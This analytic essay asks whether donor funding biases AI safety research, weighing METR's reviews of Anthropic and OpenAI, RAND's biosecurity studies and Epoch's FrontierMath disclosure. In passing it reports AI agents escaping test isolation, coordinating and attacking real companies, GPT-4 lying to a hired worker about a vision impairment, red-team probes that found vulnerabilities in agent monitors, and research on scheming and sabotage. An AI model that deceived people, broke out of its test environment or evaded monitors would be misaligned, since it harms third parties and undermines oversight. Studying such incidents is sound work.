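The prediction about remedies comes partly from Fortune's account of Weiss-Blatt's map, which depicts hundreds of groups as promoting strict regulation or even moratoriums. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, says the donors' money shaped the research agenda and political decisions, and calls California's SB 1047 perhaps the best example. The Stanford Review makes a similar claim about timing in its timeline of summer 2026, which includes METR and Redwood's investigation in the alleged campaign.

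The boldest prediction is that the funded research will never produce a null result. *Propaganda or Science*, a post about open-weight models and bioterrorism, accused Open Philanthropy of funding "research" that would always "give the same result". Smith replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded work arguing that AI isn't an important contributor to biological risk. One such paper refutes "always", but not the weaker claim that the research usually gives the same result, which a critic would need to support by counting papers.

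On the AI-ethics side, IFP (2026), a New York University site, reports a prediction about remedies as well as the usual charges of promotion and distraction. The critics it describes say that warnings of apocalypse encourage the idea that regulators should stand aside, because only the companies giving the warnings can build AI responsibly. This prediction is useful because accelerationists expect the opposite. It also conflicts with the AI-ethics critics' own worry about licensing, so a critic should choose between the two before counting proposals.

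Under the AI-ethics charge, no critic's prediction about timing applies neatly to research. Bode expected companies to issue more warnings as they prepared to go public, but a publicity department can choose its dates much more freely than a research team can. Predictions about timing are also hard to test. By 2026 some bill, model release or funding round was nearly always a few weeks away, so almost any paper would come just before one.

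Comparing companies in which donors hold shares with their rivals is a better test, but evaluators' need for access can also affect the results. Evaluators such as METR need companies' permission to use unreleased models, and may write more gently about any company that could refuse. If a report on Anthropic is mild, the reason might be that the evaluator wants to keep its access, not that a donor holds shares. Comparing the report with reports on rivals that give the same access would remove much of this problem.

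### An example with invented probabilities

Suppose a donor-funded group publishes an alarming result about what a new model can do and a harsh review of the safety practices of a company the donor has a stake in. The table gives made-up probabilities of each publication under three of the hypotheses.

| Finding | Accelerationist charge | AI-ethics charge | Unbiased, real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
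| Alarming capability result | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Harsh review of a donor-held company | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Someone who starts by thinking the three hypotheses equally likely will learn almost nothing from the alarming result. The probability of each charge rises from 33% to 35%, and the probability of unbiased research falls to 30%. More results of the same kind won't help much. Ten independent results would favour either charge over unbiased research by nearly four to one, but the results wouldn't be independent if the same people used the same methods each time. The odds between the two charges would still be even.

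The harsh review is much more informative. It favours the accelerationist charge over the AI-ethics charge by six to one, and unbiased research over the AI-ethics charge by four to one. Starting again from equal odds, the probability of the accelerationist charge rises to 55% and that of unbiased research to 36%, while that of the AI-ethics charge drops to 9%. But the review favours the accelerationist charge over unbiased research by only three to two, because an honest reviewer would quite often find something to criticise.

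A gentle review is weaker evidence in the other direction. Its probability is 0.4 under the charge that the philanthropy restrains the industry, 0.9 under the AI-ethics charge and 0.6 under unbiased research, so it favours the AI-ethics charge over unbiased research by three to two. The review may also be gentle because the company behaved well.

An AI-ethics critic might object that grantees would publish an occasional harsh review to look independent. That could be true, but then the probability of a harsh review under her charge should be higher than 0.1. If she raises it to 0.4, the same as for unbiased research, a harsh review no longer counts against her charge, but a gentle review no longer supports it, because its probability is 0.6 under both.

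Neither finding would do much to distinguish unbiased research from research by sincere people who lean toward alarm. Null results are more useful for telling them apart, provided outsiders know how many tests there were. Catalog of Bias recommends that researchers register their plans in advance. If a group registers 20 tests of dangerous abilities and publishes 12 results, all alarming, anyone can see that eight results are missing and ask why.

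## What donor-funded research has reported

Nobody seems to have compared the results of AI safety studies by who paid for them, as the Cochrane reviewers did for drug trials. The Stanford Review traces links between donors and researchers, but it hand-picks the links and doesn't count what the researchers found. Individual studies can't measure a funding effect, because someone could pick a similar dozen papers whether the donors' grantees reported alarming results 60% of the time or 95%. But one paper with a null result is enough to disprove the strongest claim, that the funded research never produces one.

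### Who pays METR

METR has published reports on both Anthropic and OpenAI, so most of the useful comparisons depend on its work. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other supporters it names include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

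METR refuses money from AI companies, and also donations made by, or at the direction of, people who work for frontier developers. It would therefore have to turn down a gift from an Anthropic founder who still works there.

METR's list of named supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so they could still be supporters. Bass traces METR's money to Moskovitz, but METR's own list is better evidence of a link to Anthropic's investors. It includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn gives through. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round. The list also includes Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric Schmidt, who invested in the same round. The list gives no amounts, so an outsider can't tell how much METR depends on either source.

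### Findings that made AI look weaker

In 2025 METR published a trial of AI coding tools whose result would be unexpected under either charge. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but it made them 19% slower (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% slower). Afterwards they still believed it had sped them up.

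Most of them were using Anthropic's Claude models. A group that wanted to advertise Anthropic's products, or to frighten people about how soon AI will do its own research, would have had good reason not to publish this result.

A follow-up began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results, where a minus sign means that the work took less time with AI:

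| Group | Change in time taken | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 newly recruited developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and put the speedup at 6% for the whole sample and 12% for tasks the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

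METR told readers not to trust the new figures and said the true speedup was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her 15% of her time overall, but if she leaves those three tasks out, the study will show no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some of the people keenest on AI.

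We would expect sincere but biased researchers to publish null results and then explain them away. METR's explanation fits that pattern, but it is also convincing because the developers themselves described what they had done. METR published its data too, so anyone who thinks it overstated the problem can check, as TFD did.

In a survey about the value AI tools add to people's work, METR (2026) found that its own employees reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. METR suggested this was because they remembered the earlier trial, in which people had overestimated their own speed.

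### Biological weapons and long timelines

In an early RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked small teams of researchers to play terrorists planning an attack. Some teams had a chatbot as well as the internet, while others had only the internet. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups. RAND's interim report, three months earlier, had described worrying answers from chatbots but had not compared teams with and without them.

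Open Philanthropy had given RAND $10 million for biosecurity the previous spring. A grant to an institution isn't payment for a particular result, but RAND knew what worried one of its large funders and published a reassuring finding anyway. This is a counterexample to the claim that institutions funded by Open Philanthropy always reach the same conclusion.

The exercise is now mainly of historical interest because it tested models from 2023. So few teams took part that it could easily have missed a modest effect. In 2025 RAND also published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which argues that newer models do add to the danger.

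*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a harder test, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. People with AI did slightly better on most individual tasks. A pooled estimate made them 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with a real benefit from AI or with none.

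Donors have also funded forecasts that make AI look less urgent. Coefficient Giving provides most of the funding for the Forecasting Research Institute, according to The Stanford Review. In June 2026 the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) expects it in 2047. The definition was demanding, because the AI had to beat all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Even so, a donor trying to cause panic would be unlikely to want a forecast 24 years away.

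METR, RAND and the institute each published a deflating result, and each also published something suggesting that AI was more capable than that result implied. The institute, for instance, says that recent benchmark scores suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. AI did improve quickly in these years, so honest researchers would have had to say much the same, though a suspicious reader will see a habit of softening unwelcome news. Qualifying only the reassuring results would be more suspicious, and METR, at least, has put plenty of caveats on alarming ones.

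### METR's reviews of Anthropic

According to Protos's summary, Bass claims that money tied to Anthropic supports "curiously positive safety reviews" from METR. METR has done five reviews of Anthropic's own assessments of the risk from its models.

| Published | Subject | Verdict on the risk | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low | Three significant issues, including that the model might pursue bad aims without its written reasoning showing it |
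| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Several weak claims, and tests the model may have recognised as tests |
| May 2026 | Automation of research by Opus 4.6 | Very low | The evidence in Anthropic's report doesn't support its conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misaligned behaviour by newer models | Low | Doubts about the method |
| November 2026 | Automation of research by newer models | Low | Models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

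Bass is right about the verdicts, because METR agreed with Anthropic every time that the risk of catastrophe was low. But an honest reviewer might well have agreed too, since no catastrophe has happened and the older models weren't very capable. METR's reasons are more informative, and some were unflattering.

In the May review, METR (2026) objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. It found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. *METR's updated review* of the same section, written after METR saw the changes Anthropic planned, still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

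Similarly, in its March review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but it would have been less sure if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

The first review, METR's assessment of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), has the most awkward connections. Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote the report, was still helping to run Open Philanthropy in 2022, when it recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

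METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) became milder during drafting. An earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one listed 9 minor and 3 significant. METR said that Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the risk report. A good review should lead to such fixes, but a reader who sees only the final version can't tell whether the company corrected its mistakes or the reviewer softened its criticism. METR addressed this in March and May 2026 by publishing two versions of each review and recommending the original.

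Anthropic's control over what METR can publish is a more direct problem than any donor's influence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto their October review or redact any part of it. They said Anthropic made no redactions, and that they changed some wording and improved a method after its feedback but kept their conclusions. thezvi summarized METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. Reviewers who know the company can block publication may write more cautiously even if nobody asks them to.

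METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold by then. It also said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" how much the company's research was speeding up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was then planning to go public later in November.

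METR had announced that Anthropic's AI was helping to build its own successor, which an AI-ethics critic could call excellent publicity and which investors may well have liked. But METR also said that Anthropic had understated a risk to the public and might already have passed a point at which it had planned to have stronger safeguards, information that someone hired to sell shares would have left out.

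### OpenAI as the comparison

METR and Redwood's August 2026 report on OpenAI was far more damaging than anything METR had written about Anthropic. METR and Redwood found that large numbers of supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and joined the attack on Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a grant from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor has put Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. Someone who looked only at the outcomes would say that donors' money produced a harsh report on OpenAI and mild ones on Anthropic, the company they had invested in.

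But in the OpenAI case METR was investigating an attack that had already happened, while in its Anthropic reviews it was judging the company's arguments about what might happen. The first kind of report will usually be more alarming, even if the same organization writes both.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into outside companies' real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported finding no others as serious. In OpenAI's case, many agents acted together to get out of a test, so a reviewer with no ties to either company might also have judged it more harshly.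 METR could make a much fairer comparison by investigating Anthropic's four incidents with the access it had at OpenAI.

Two similar tests at Anthropic and OpenAI allow a closer comparison. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, the testers found "several novel vulnerabilities" at Anthropic and "a number of novel vulnerabilities" at OpenAI. These descriptions don't show which company's monitoring was worse. But METR published weaknesses at both companies, starting with Anthropic, whose investors help fund METR's work.

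The Future of Life Institute's grades fit the charge of favouritism better. In July 2025 its AI Safety Index gave these overall marks, based on the judgement of a panel of outside experts:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Meta | D |
| Zhipu AI | F |
| DeepSeek | F |

Tallinn co-founded the institute and invested in Anthropic, which ranked first in the index. Favouritism could explain that ranking, but so could Anthropic publishing more about its safety work, because the index relied heavily on public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic's C+ in the December 2025 edition was a low grade for a company supposedly being favoured, and OpenAI received the same grade. The panel gave no company, including Anthropic, better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from becoming an existential threat.

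An outsider could check for favouritism by hiding the companies' names from a new panel and asking it to grade the same evidence. If Anthropic still came first, the reviewers' loyalty to the company couldn't explain the result. The new grades could still reflect a bias in the choice of questions, so the panel should also say which questions it would add or drop.

### One company's speed, measured by different people

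Comparing how people with different sources of funding answer the same question is a better test than comparing companies. In 2026, several groups estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR then spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing employees. Its best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI.

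These estimates measure different things and are closer than they look. If progress now runs at twice last year's pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without the extra help from AI it would run at 1.2 times last year's pace. Anthropic's research would therefore be about 1.7 times (2 divided by 1.2) as fast as it would be without that help. Last year's research already used some AI, so the total speedup from AI would be a bit higher. METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's "not yet twice", though METR's estimate was for a slightly later date and METR thought the company's public account too modest.

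Other figures come from people with different interests:

- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under his assumptions, AI had more than doubled a researcher's output. He said that others at METR disagreed.
- Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.
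- Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which METR used, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The 12-fold figure shows how misleading it can be to ask people how productive they feel. If researchers did 12 times as much useful work, a mere doubling in the pace of improvement would be surprising, unless something else was holding them back. METR's 2025 trial is another reason for doubt, because its developers thought they were faster when they were slower. Of these estimates, the one from the donors' grantee was lower than the one from the company's own employees.

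But METR's estimate was higher than the company's official one, which an accelerationist could cite as a sign of alarmism. METR doesn't seem to have set out to find a high number. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A donor who selects researchers for their beliefs benefits most when their findings confirm those beliefs, but here the researchers found more acceleration than they had expected. The estimates in Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, had also been rising. thezvi cites estimates of at least 1.5 times and then about 1.7 times, and says that including the newer unreleased models brought the figure to about 1.9.

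Nobody outside Anthropic can properly check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons may be true, but the public still has to trust METR for much of the estimate. METR also depended on data from Anthropic, so its agreement with the company is weaker confirmation than if the two had measured separately.

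### Reports from government and from companies

The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute's findings offer a partial check on donor-funded research. It reported an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 during its cyber tests. In 2026 the institute, donor-funded nonprofits, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported AI agents taking unauthorised actions in security tests, so donors did not invent this danger.

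The institute isn't fully independent, however. It is one of METR's named supporters, and a government body that tests AI for dangers has some reason to find them. Its staff may also share many of METR's assumptions. Tests by people who expected to find nothing, perhaps paid for by a company that sells no AI, would be a stricter check.

Funding may affect how an incident is interpreted more than whether it is reported. Anthropic told Congress that its models' intrusions were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this explanation, according to Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic disclosed the incidents, but its first explanation was the one most favorable to its product. This is closer to the funding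 effect in medicine than to a strategy of spreading fear.

### Whether researchers overstate the evidence for scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute criticised AI safety research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue aims their developers don't share. They compared it to research in the 1960s and 1970s on teaching language to apes. Many of the ape researchers became fond of their animals, relied on striking anecdotes, and saw grammar in gestures that had simpler explanations. Summerfield and colleagues thought parts of the research on scheming had similar faults. They said it often lacked proper control conditions and a clear theory of what scheming is, and described models in words that assume human motives.

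In 2023, the group that later became METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on a task that required solving a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out robots. The model asked a hired worker to solve it and told him that it had a vision impairment. Articles and speeches repeated the story for years, usually without mentioning that a human researcher had operated the browser for the model. The model did lie, but one conversation can't show how often a model lies or whether it would do so without help.

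Safety researchers can fairly reply that one example is sometimes enough. A single good case disproves the claim that AI models never deceive people, and early demonstrations can justify funding better experiments. These replies support the claim that something can happen, but not that it happens often or that a particular model wants to escape, and readers tend to remember the more dramatic claims.

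The events of 2026 also answer part of the criticism. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, which shows that bad behaviour isn't limited to contrived experiments. But the attack doesn't prove that the agents had lasting secret aims. METR thought they were mostly trying to understand how the test would score them. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, and may have thought the systems they broke into weren't real. One can be very worried about both cases without calling either scheming.

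Summerfield and colleagues also noted that a small group of people with overlapping beliefs had written much of this research. White hat bias, which comes from conviction rather than greed, would explain the faults well. Their argument does not particularly support the idea that donors ordered the results. A donor may still have worsened the problem by hiring more people who shared those beliefs, and comparing scheming studies by funder could test that.

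People can also exaggerate a result when they retell it. Rodriguez presents a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose largest donor, according to The Stanford Review, is Coefficient Giving. She opened her account of METR's November findings by saying that it "may be the scariest AI report I've ever seen". She gave METR's range and said that the estimate applied to tasks that are easy to measure. Her account is fair on the facts, but its tone is much more frightening than METR's. Someone could apply the method Cope and Allison used for research on sugary drinks by collecting every article that cites METR's 2025 trial or its November report, and counting how many overstate the finding and how many understate it.

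### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

The clearest failure to disclose funding involved money from OpenAI rather than from a donor. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI and has received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

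OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and that Epoch had held back a separate set of problems to check the results. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that Epoch should have been more transparent and said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure.

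This case is a good example for AI-ethics critics, even though no safety donor gained from it. A group that readers regarded as independent had taken money from an AI company, and the company used the group's test to advertise its product. The secrecy mattered even if the score was accurate, because readers would have questioned the score more if they had known who paid.

Epoch's later conduct was better. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and published a score of about 10%, which embarrassed the company that had paid for the benchmark. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI's earlier one was dishonest, because OpenAI may have used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different selection of problems. Epoch AI's *support us* now lists work for clients including xAI, Anthropic, METR and the British government, so readers can check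 for a conflict of interest before trusting a score.
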